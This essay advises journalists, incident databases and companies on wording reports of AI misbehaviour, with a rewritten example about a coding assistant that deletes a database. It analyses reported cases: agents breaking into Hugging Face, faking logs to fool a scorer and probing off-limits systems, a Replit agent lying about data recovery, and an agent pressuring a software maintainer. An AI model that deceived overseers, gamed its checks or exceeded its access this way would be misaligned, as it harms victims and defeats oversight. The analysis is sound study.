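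Before the incident, researchers at the UK's AI Security Institute had asked when this vocabulary is justified. In *Lessons from a Chimp*, Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues (2025) reviewed studies of AI "scheming", the covert and strategic pursuit of goals that people don't want an AI to have, and compared them with attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach apes sign language. Those projects produced anecdotes such as that of a chimpanzee who signed "water bird" on seeing a swan. Then the psychologist Herb Terrace recorded all of one chimpanzee's sessions and found that the trainers had been prompting the signs without realizing it.

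Summerfield and colleagues say an agent deceives when it misleads another with false information while privately holding an accurate representation of the facts. They advise caution with the word "deception" when researchers can't establish both conditions, but they accept that mental terms are sometimes reasonable descriptions of what a model does.

The test rules out plain error, which is a common cause of false chatbot output. Suppose the engineer asks the coding assistant whether the cleanup went well, and it replies that every important file is intact. If the assistant never checked, the reply is false and careless but not a lie. The reply looks more like a lie if the assistant had already processed a warning that named the customer database, and even more so if it correctly lists the missing folder when someone else asks. Likewise, the Replit agent's false claim that nobody could restore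 Jason Lemkin's data was a lie only if the agent had registered that recovery was possible.

Passing the test doesn't show whose idea the deception was. In one study that Summerfield and colleagues discuss, researchers told a model to answer questions wrongly. It answered the same questions correctly under other instructions, so it evidently had the right answers. An employee who lies on orders still lies, and perhaps the model did too, but it would be false to say that "the AI chose to hide its abilities". The story that GPT-4 posed as a blind person to get a worker to solve an online puzzle also leaves unclear whose idea the deception was. A researcher had suggested hiring the worker and did the web browsing for the model, and nobody has published the prompts.

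Summerfield and colleagues are also wary of treating a model's written reasoning as its thoughts. In one experiment, models that had relied on a hint mentioned it only 20 to 30 percent of the time. The researchers compare a model to an actor, whose cruelty on stage reveals little about the person playing the part. Many of the studies they review used invented scenarios to nudge models toward bad behavior, and an actor would play along with such scenarios too.

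That last criticism applies much less to the Hugging Face incident. Nobody wrote a script in which agents attack a real company, and the damage was real. METR also did some of the counting that Summerfield and colleagues had found missing. However, it left much of the analysis to AI agents that it calls "often-unreliable", and OpenAI could redact non-public details. The records are still reasoning text and have the weakness that Summerfield and colleagues describe, but that weakness is mainly that models leave things out. When an agent writes that it will fake a log and the log then turns out to be fake, the text and the action support each other.

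### What each verb needs

The same approach works for other words that people use about models.

| Phrase | What it implies | What would establish it |
|---|---|---|
| "Lied" | The model asserted something false, had registered the truth and aimed to mislead | The truth in material it had processed, an accurate answer elsewhere, and a purpose that the falsehood served |
| "Cheated" | It knowingly broke a rule, or defeated the point of a task, to gain by it | The instructions, and signs that it had registered the limit |
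| "Wanted" something | Its behavior was organized around getting that thing | New routes to the same end when one closes, and no interest in routes that lead elsewhere |
| "Went rogue" | It acted against known limits, without direction, and out of character | The instructions and safeguards in force, and how often the model does the same in the same situation |

**Lied.** METR found that at least 20 percent of the agents in its records were clearly interested in tampering with the record of their own actions, and at least 96 of them, about 7 percent, had made it show something other than what they had done. These agents knew the record was false. One planned a "sanitized fake trajectory" and reasoned that the fake "could be detailed enough" for the scorer to accept. This meets Summerfield and colleagues' test for attempted deception about as clearly as possible without reading the model's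 internal states directly.

In every case METR saw, the agents were trying to trick the automated scorer, not a person, and OpenAI also found little sign of attempts to fool human reviewers. The agents believed the scorer would check how they had found their answers, but OpenAI had never set up such a check, so their efforts were wasted. The falsifications METR noticed were small trials, though it can't rule out larger ones that it missed. It is therefore accurate to say that the agents tried to deceive an automated scorer, but "the agents lied to OpenAI" goes beyond the evidence. "Lied" is also slightly awkward because a doctored log is closer to forgery than to a false statement.

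It is often hard to say whether a model cheated because the rule is unclear. OpenAI points out that developers may want a capable agent to find shortcuts, which makes it difficult to decide which ones to discourage in training. An engineer will usually be pleased, for example, if an assistant finds an existing program that does the job. Summerfield and colleagues criticize a study of chess-playing models whose definition of a "hack" included unexpected moves, which may just be bad ones. They accept the claim of hacking for one model, o3, which tried to rewrite the board position in 74 percent of its games.

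In the Hugging Face case, there is good evidence that the agents knew their method wasn't allowed. METR found that agents recognized the attack as outside their task and joined in anyway. They also disguised what they did, which they would have had no reason to do if they thought it was allowed. This evidence counts against Fortune's July heading that the AI "didn't know it was hacking". Saying that a model didn't know something is a claim about its state, just as saying that it knew would be, and Fortune ran the heading a month before anyone outside OpenAI had reported on the agents' reasoning.

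The agents "wanted" to pass their tests, in Goedecke's sense of the word. They tried several quite different ways to pass, and OpenAI reports that 93 percent of the tasks they discussed on the message board were among the 198 that no model had ever solved. Agents with a solvable task had less need to look for a way around it. By the same standard, Catalini is right that they did not want to escape. They got onto the internet because it might help with the test, and METR found that activity around Hugging Face dropped once many agents' runs had ended and the attack had produced little that would help trick the scorer.

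"Sacrificed themselves" needs more qualification than Patel gives it. Some agents ran experiments that could ruin their own chances of passing, to help the rest. But the recruiting agents looked for others with little working time left, and told at least one that it would lose nothing because the scorer would disqualify it anyway. Sacrifice implies giving up something of value, and some of these volunteers had little left to give up. None of this shows that any agent felt a desire, which Seth fears readers will assume.

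By Higgins's definition, "went rogue" fits the attack on Hugging Face better than Higgins allows. OpenAI had tried to isolate the agents, nobody told them to attack Hugging Face, and METR found that they knew it was out of bounds. Higgins was writing mostly about later reports, in which OpenAI's agents got into government databases while collecting data. Higgins argues that OpenAI had apparently not restricted those agents. If so, "rogue" is unfounded there, and "OpenAI let its agents loose on the web without clear limits" may be closer to the truth. Higgins also claims that AI can't take independent actions at all, which is hard to reconcile with Higgins's own description of agents that will use "whatever means are available".

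A better objection to "rogue" is that it suggests a stray individual. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents in these tests, and most never joined the message board. But of the 533 that METR counted as established on the board when the attack started, over 90 percent quickly took part. For these models in that situation, joining was normal. OpenAI's review of the training suggests why. One agent was rewarded for copying a hidden reference answer into its submission, which reinforced the behavior, and probing of off-limits systems became more common during a training run. "Went rogue" is accurate in that the agents had no orders to attack, but it obscures how common the behavior was in that group and how training may have encouraged it.

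Evidence like this takes time to gather. According to The Decoder, METR wants independent investigators to establish after such incidents whether an agent actively deceived people, whether it would have done something worse in other circumstances, and whether particular training runs reinforced the behavior. METR expects a full investigation to take weeks or months. Someone writing on the first day with only a company's statement can seldom support any of the four phrases.

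### Goals and responsibility

The two sides in the argument over human terms often answer different questions. Goedecke and Patel mostly defend the claim that agents have goals in some useful sense, while Higgins and Catalini mostly worry that OpenAI will escape responsibility. These positions are compatible, and the comparisons people already make about other agents show why.

A company can be to blame for what its employees do, even though employees clearly have goals. Goedecke imagines a group of overenthusiastic interns at OpenAI who hack Hugging Face as part of their project. Nobody would need to prove that the interns lacked minds before blaming OpenAI for assigning the project and failing to supervise them. The interns would also be at fault, but that needn't reduce OpenAI's blame.

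A dog that pushes through a loose gate to get at a neighbor's chickens wants the chickens, but it can't be at fault in the path model's sense because it can't understand the norm. The blame goes to the owner who left the gate loose. If the dog has got out twice before, the owner looks worse, and nobody would defend the owner by saying that the dog acted on its own. The dog with earlier escapes is closer to the Hugging Face case, since OpenAI's agents had already reached the internet in May and taken over an internal system in June.

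A company has goals only in the sense that Goedecke gives to "Amazon wants", yet it can be liable because the law treats it as a person. Responsibility therefore doesn't require a feeling mind, and having goals isn't enough for it. Axios' headline that OpenAI "saw warning signs" raises the same difficulty as a mental verb about a model. Staff on call saw an alert in June, but OpenAI writes that the leaders responsible for its response did not understand what the message board was or why it mattered. Whether "OpenAI saw" is accurate depends on whose knowledge counts as the company's, which California and OpenAI will probably argue about in court.

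Goedecke slightly overstates the case in calling the two questions "entirely unrelated". Under the path model, blame depends partly on foresight. If agents pursue their goals by unexpected routes, their maker is less to blame when it had no way of knowing they would, and more to blame when it has already watched them do it. OpenAI describes a "rare and unexpected confluence of events", while California calls the attack entirely foreseeable. Both can grant that the agents had goals, and their disagreement depends on what OpenAI's staff knew in June. Goals that came from OpenAI's own training also tie it more closely to the result than an employer is tied to an intern's private ambitions.

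The critics may still be right that readers treat the two questions as one, even if they are separate. The evidence so far gives limited support to that concern. Carro and Lagnado's participants still put heavy blame on the negligent developer when the AI had chosen to hack the bank, but they had read about the skipped tests in the story. Headlines about rogue agents usually leave such facts out, and no experiment has compared readers of "rogue AI hacks company" with readers of "OpenAI's agents hack company".

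## How should journalists, incident reports and AI companies word model misbehavior?

Newsroom advice on AI mostly starts with words to avoid. In August 2023, the Associated Press (AP) added guidance on covering AI to its stylebook, which many American newsrooms follow. According to Meir's summary in *AI guidance, terms added to AP Stylebook*, reporters shouldn't give AI systems human traits or gendered pronouns, and should remember that the people who build them have their own biases and aims. In September 2026, AP said more bluntly on X that AI systems "do not think, feel, want or understand".

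*AI Bros Are Having a Meltdown* (Landymore, 2026) collects objections from people at three AI companies. Alan Rozenshtein of Anthropic doubted that a style book should make such confident metaphysical claims. Henry Shevlin, a philosopher at Google DeepMind, pointed out that an AP film review had described a fictional robot, Optimus Prime, as mourning and loving, and that people use such words all the time without meaning them literally. Dean Ball of OpenAI wrote that AIs "clearly think and understand", and that a definition of thinking is flawed if it excludes systems that can independently solve Millennium Problems, some of the most famous problems in mathematics.

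Shevlin is right that most such phrases are harmless. Nobody who reads that a printer "doesn't want to work" suspects it of malice. Reports of harm are different, because intent is one of the things readers are trying to find out. Rozenshtein identified another weakness in AP's post. It unnecessarily commits reporters to a theory of what AI systems are. A reporter who has only a company's press release can't support "the model wanted to escape", whether or not models can want things.

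### Where the advice agrees and conflicts

Nearly everyone who gives advice on this wants writers to name the people involved. AP tells reporters to explain who built a system and who could be affected by it, and its 2023 guidance added who makes money from it. Brookings suggests that instead of "AI verifies identity", a statute can specify which contractor uses a face-matching program, which developer trained it, and what thresholds apply. Bender and Inie (2026), in *How to talk about "AI" without adding to the anthropomorphization*, suggest replacements for individual phrases, such as "the students used ChatGPT" for "ChatGPT assisted students".

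These writers' reasons differ more than their advice. Ahmed (2026), in *'Going rogue'*, thinks the vocabulary is convenient for AI companies, because people who believe that agents act autonomously will expect less of the humans who built them. Ahmed borrows the term "accountability laundering" from the researcher Kate Crawford, who describes a shell game in which the designer, the deployer, the business client and the user can each say that nobody knows yet who is responsible. Bender and Inie (2026), in *We Need to Talk About How We Talk About 'AI'*, object mainly that human terms hide the limits of the technology. Brookings adds that a regulator can't test whether a system "sees" an apple but can test how often it labels a photograph correctly. Davis worries in *AI needs a new vocabulary* (an op-ed in the trade magazine Editor and Publisher, November 2026) that human terms can exaggerate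 the threat.

These goals can conflict. To frighten readers less, a writer might report that a coding assistant that deleted a customer database "produced an undesirable output." That wording avoids exaggeration but makes the company's failure sound trivial. Alarming wording can also be accurate, as in "OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face without instructions to do so."

Three terms divide the guides most clearly:

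| Term | AP | Bender and Inie | A third view |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Hallucination" | Still allows it | "Undesirable output" | Brookings: the word lumps together several different problems |
| "AI agent" | Allows it, with an explanation of the specific use | "Probabilistic, unverified software manipulator" | Freire and colleagues: "agentic tool" |
| "Artificial intelligence" | Uses it | "Probabilistic automation", or the name of the system | Brookings: it can stand in for a more precise description |

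PetaPixel's *AP Stylebook Was Asked to Ban 'Hallucinate' When Referring to AI Mistakes* (2026) reports that in August 2026 someone asked AP on Bluesky to ban "hallucinate" as inaccurate and friendly to the industry. AP kept the word but seemed open to revisiting it. The most useful objection, from Brookings, is that the word covers missing source material, unclear prompts, tampered training data and text that merely sounds plausible. "Undesirable output" is vaguer still, since it would also cover rude text. Reporters can avoid both terms by describing the particular failure, as in "the chatbot cited a court case that doesn't exist".

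AP's 2026 stylebook has a new entry on "AI agent", which covers systems designed to act autonomously on behalf of a person or institution (Roush, 2026, *AP Stylebook expands artificial intelligence entry*). Bender and Inie chose their replacement term partly for its "suitably gross" acronym, and they welcome better ideas. The term works as criticism, but few editors would print it, and "unverified" would be false of a thoroughly tested system. Freire and colleagues define an "agentic tool" as one that can pursue goals with some independence while people set its objectives, limits and conditions of use, which describes the coding assistant well. But "agentic" is jargon, and "AI agent" works as well if the sentence also names whoever the agent was working for.

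Much of this advice fits chatbots and classifiers better than it fits agents. "The students used ChatGPT" is a good correction because the students did choose to use it. Applying the same correction mechanically to the deleted database gives "the engineer used the assistant to delete the database", which is false. Brookings recommends operational verbs like "classify", "score" and "rank", but none of them describes a change to anything outside the system. Agents delete files, send messages and buy things, and those verbs are just as plain.

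Anika Collier Navaroli runs into a similar difficulty in the October 2026 Columbia Journalism Review column *AI Can't Really 'Go Rogue'*. Navaroli compares AI agents to a child who got an iPad onto a hotel's Wi-Fi without help, having learned on an earlier vacation that the password was just a last name and a room number. The comparison is a good joke about the vocabulary, since nobody would write that the child had escaped containment. But it explains an agent's behavior by likening it to a motivated person, which is close to the habit that the column warns against. It also includes two facts that a reader would want in a serious case: the child did something no adult had asked for, and the hotel had a password that a child could guess.

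AP's list of banned verbs doesn't cover phrases like "on its own". In November, AP reported on the California lawsuit and said the AI had hacked a company "on its own". The phrase doesn't attribute thoughts, feelings or wants to the AI, but it is still a large claim about who was in control.

### What incident forms require

Formal reports could solve the problem differently, with a required field for each party. The AI Incident Database, a public archive of alleged harms and near harms, comes closest to this. Its editors fill in separate fields for the alleged developer, the alleged deployer, the harmed or nearly harmed parties and the systems involved. The *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database* (Atherton and McGregor, 2026) defines the developer as whoever built, trained or supplied the technology, and the deployer as whoever selected, operated, authorized or intentionally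 used it.

That second definition is broad enough to include employers, platforms and attackers, as well as ordinary users, who have no field of their own. In the deleted database case, the firm that connected the assistant to its live records and the engineer who asked for tidier files would both be deployers.

Atherton and McGregor's pattern for a description starts with the deployer or user, who "used or operated" a system, and then reports what the system did and whom it harmed. They tell editors to leave out speculative motives and their own interpretation of anyone's intent. An event qualifies only if the harm probably wouldn't have happened in much the same way without the AI. They warn that listing a system as "implicated" doesn't mean that it was solely responsible or that its developer broke the law. When a company admits an event but disputes the blame, editors should state the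 event directly and use words like "allegedly" only for what is still in dispute.

Atherton and McGregor's rules don't strictly require an editor to name a company. They call the rules defaults and discourage routine "Unknown" tags, so an editor whose sources don't identify the developer can presumably leave that field empty.

The framework from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), *Towards a common reporting framework for AI incidents* (Perset, Aranda and Rispal, 2025), is more permissive. It lists 29 criteria and makes seven mandatory: a title, a description, how the AI relates to the incident, information about the person submitting the report, supporting material, severity and type of harm. One optional item covers the organization that developed or deployed the system, and the system's name is also optional. A complete report could therefore identify the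 person who filed it without naming any company. Countries that adopt the framework can make more of the criteria mandatory.

The public web form *Report an AI, algorithmic or automation incident or controversy* has a required question about which organizations developed, operated or deployed the system, and an optional one about the system's name.

| Form | Developer and deployer | User | Can the writer finish without naming a company? |
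|---|---|---|---|
| Atherton and McGregor's guide | A field for each | Counted as a deployer | Apparently, if the sources identify none |
| OECD framework | One optional item for both | An optional item on wrongful use | Yes |
| Public web form | One required question for both | No question | No |

Article 73 of the European Union's AI Act requires the provider of a high-risk system, usually its developer, to notify national authorities of a serious incident. The authorities then know who the developer is, even if the report is evasive. This wouldn't help with the invented case, because a general coding assistant probably isn't high-risk under the act.

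*From Incidents to Insights* (2025), an analysis of 962 incidents and 4,743 related reports in the AI Incident Database, found that having identifiable responsible parties didn't necessarily lead to more accountability. Whether anyone responded, and how, depended heavily on who had built the technology, who was harmed and how badly. The database's fields and the OECD's 29 criteria also have no place for what the developer or deployer knew beforehand. Under the path model of blame, that is one of the main things a reader needs to know.

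### How company disclosures compare

OpenAI's August report on the Hugging Face break-in would satisfy any of these forms. It covers the systems, the victim, and OpenAI's role as both developer and deployer. It also discloses the warnings OpenAI had before the attack, which the forms don't require. A database entry would probably omit those warnings, since Atherton and McGregor recommend about 500 characters. Someone who reads only that summary could learn who was involved but not that OpenAI had been warned, which is the most damaging fact.

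The OECD framework allows for better wording than Amazon's rebuttal over its cloud outage, which blamed "user error, not AI error". The framework, by Perset and colleagues, lets a submitter choose several answers to how the AI relates to the incident, including "direct cause", "contributing factor" and "human error". Amazon could truthfully have chosen the last two.

A disclosure from the UK's AI Security Institute, which tests companies' models, shows how much plain verbs can convey. In the passages Ahmed quotes, an agent "tried to insert malicious code into an open-source project" and created fake online identities to pressure the project's maintainer, who refused the code. A reader learns what the agent did, to whom, and what stopped it, without any claim about its feelings. But those passages don't cover who gave the agent a way to contact real people. Under the database's definitions,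 the deployer was whoever ran the test, apparently the institute.

Ahmed also quotes the neuroscientist Anil Seth saying that, in "the Anthropic case", the agents did exactly what humans had told them. The institute, whose most serious case involved an Anthropic model, reported that deception appeared "without specific prompting". The two statements may be about different tests. If they are about the same one, they can't both be right, and a reader would need to see the instructions to decide between them.

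Since 2022 the AI Incident Database has also had a form for organizations to report on incidents they were involved in (Schwartz, 2022, *Introducing AI Incident Responses*). Its editors publish short assessments of these reports, with a heading for what is missing. They credited Facebook with a clear account of a network that had used its services to manipulate people, and described the containment, but noted that Facebook did not say how it would prevent a recurrence. Reporters could usefully check what any company statement leaves out.

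### A procedure

The advice, the forms and the experiments together suggest six steps:

1. **Report what the system did, in plain action verbs.** "Deleted", "sent", "generated" and "overwrote" are usually enough.
2. **Name who built it, who deployed it and what access they gave it.**
3. **Report what the user asked for**, in the user's own words if possible.
4. **Report what the developer and deployer knew beforehand and which safeguard was missing.** If nobody has established this yet, write that.
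5. **Use a mental verb only next to its evidence.**
6. **Attribute generated text to the prompt that produced it**, and get explanations from people.

From the first three steps, readers learn who chose the harmful act, the fact that moved blame most in Carro and Lagnado's bank experiments. The fourth step covers foresight and the ability to prevent the harm. Carro and Lagnado's participants could not have learned from any verb that the developer had skipped its tests.

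The fourth step is also the easiest to abuse. "The company has not said whether it had seen similar deletions" sounds damning even if nobody asked. A reporter should ask the company, allow reasonable time for an answer, and tell readers if the deadline was short.

The closest test of this kind of advice is von Schneidemesser and Caviola's crash study, in which adding facts changed how readers assigned responsibility more than changing verbs did. The closest test for AI is Hou and colleagues' study, in which articles that described AI in less humanlike terms barely changed how people assigned responsibility in unrelated cases. Neither study tests these six steps. Bender and Inie built their list by sorting humanlike phrases into categories, so it shows what to replace but doesn't measure how the replacements affect readers. The six steps therefore rely mostly on adding facts, where the evidence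 is better, and treat verb choice mainly as a matter of accuracy.

### The deleted database, rewritten

**The headline.** An editor in a hurry might write "Rogue AI wipes out firm's customer data". On the first day nobody knows whether the assistant broke any rule, so "rogue" has no support, and "AI" could mean almost anything. A better headline is two words longer:

> Coding assistant deletes firm's customer database during file cleanup

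This headline includes the system, the act, the victim and roughly what the engineer had asked for. It leaves out the developer, whose name would mean little to most readers if the company is obscure. Atherton and McGregor's rule is that a title should make sense to someone who knows none of the people or places in it. The developer can go in the first sentence of the story, along with the fact that the firm's systems let the assistant delete live records.

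The headline should change when new facts emerge. If the developer's testers had seen the assistant remove the wrong folders, "Testers saw coding assistant delete wrong folders before firm lost its data" is better than "Developer knew assistant was dangerous", because it identifies who knew and doesn't imply that the testers' warning reached anyone senior.

**The incident report.** A description for a database could read as follows, with real names in place of "the firm" and "the developer":

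> On May 4, an engineer at the firm asked a coding assistant to tidy project files. The assistant, which the developer built and the firm had connected to its live systems, ran a command that deleted several folders, including the one that held the customer database. The firm has not established whether the assistant displayed the command before running it or whether a backup can restore the data. The developer has not said whether it had seen similar deletions in testing.

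That is under 500 characters, and two of its four sentences cover what nobody has established. On the OECD form, the writer could choose "direct cause" for the assistant but would have to leave the optional item on autonomy blank for now. A human was "in the loop" if the assistant waited for approval, but probably not if it ran the command unannounced.

**The company statements.** Firms that lose data often write something like "Some customer information was lost in an error involving a third-party AI tool". This names no one, and "third-party" quietly moves the fault outside the firm. The firm could write to its customers instead:

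> On Monday, a coding assistant deleted our customer database. One of our engineers had asked it to tidy some project files. We had connected the assistant to our live systems, which is why it could reach your records. We don't yet know whether our backup works, and we will write to you again by Thursday.

"We" is the subject of the sentence about access, because giving access was the firm's act. The firm doesn't claim to have deleted the data, which would be false, and it doesn't blame the engineer. The developer needs a statement of its own, since it controls the facts that the firm lacks:

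> Our coding assistant deleted a customer database while carrying out a request to tidy files. We are checking our test records for similar deletions and will publish what we find.

Suppose the engineer now types an angry question and the assistant generates a reply that begins "I panicked". That sentence will be the most quotable part of the incident, as the Replit agent's confession was. But the reply mostly shows what sort of text follows an angry question, so a careful reporter would write that the assistant generated text describing panic when the engineer demanded an explanation. The reporter would then ask the firm for the command log, which can show what the assistant ran and when.

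### Objections

Some critics would always make the company the subject. In the invented case, "The developer's negligence destroyed a customer database" assigns responsibility, but on the first day it would be a guess. It also omits that the assistant removed a folder nobody had asked it to remove. Other firms that use the same assistant need that fact most, because it means careful instructions may not protect them.

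Bender and Inie admit that their versions can be clunky and longer, but think that slowing down isn't necessarily bad. Headline writers need to be brief, but they can name the company with a possessive. "OpenAI's agents hack Hugging Face" is shorter than "Rogue AI agents hack Hugging Face". One of Atherton and McGregor's example titles uses a possessive to name a law firm whose court filing contained AI-generated errors. The possessive is ambiguous when the developer and the deployer are different companies, because "the firm's coding assistant" could mean that the firm built it. The first sentence of the story then has to make clear who built it.

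Engineers might object that naming the people involved defeats the purpose of a review. Many software teams run blame-free reviews, in which they reconstruct a failure without identifying or punishing the person who triggered it, because people who expect punishment hide their mistakes. Other industries face the same problem. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) draws on nine case studies from safety-critical industries and lists reporter anonymity, voluntary reporting and near-miss reporting among the design choices for AI incident reporting.

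The objection holds for individuals but not for organizations, which can't be frightened out of reporting in the same way and have the power to change the safeguards. The six steps don't require the engineer's name, and "an engineer" tells customers all they need, although it won't hide the person's identity at a firm with two engineers. Even an internal blame-free review needs sentences that identify who or what acted. "The engineer asked for a cleanup, the assistant ran the command, and our settings allowed it" blames no one and still gives the order of events, while "The database was deleted" gives the reviewers nothing to fix. Companies sometimes also leave out who acted in public statements, which protects the company more than its staff. xAI had good reason not to name the employee behind its "unauthorized modification" in May 2025, but it could have explained what that person's job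 was and how the change got past review.

"User error" is sometimes correct. Suppose that, according to the logs, the assistant displayed a command that listed the customer folder, and the engineer approved it. The engineer made a mistake, and leaving it out would be unfair to the developer. But "the engineer approved a command that listed the customer folder" is more informative than "user error", because it helps readers judge how bad the mistake was. They may also want to know whether the folder was second on a list of three or fortieth on a list of sixty, and whether the engineer had already approved a hundred harmless commands that day. If the safeguard depended on a tired person reading every line, the developer and the firm chose to rely on it. Under the OECD framework, a writer can tick "human error" and other answers too.

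A company's lawyers will probably dislike the fourth step most, since a sentence about what the company knew beforehand could turn up in a lawsuit. OpenAI was much more candid about its flattering ChatGPT update than in the Raine case. Lawyers have less reason to object to "We are checking our test records", which contains no admission and is much safer than "We had no warning" if someone later finds a warning in the records.
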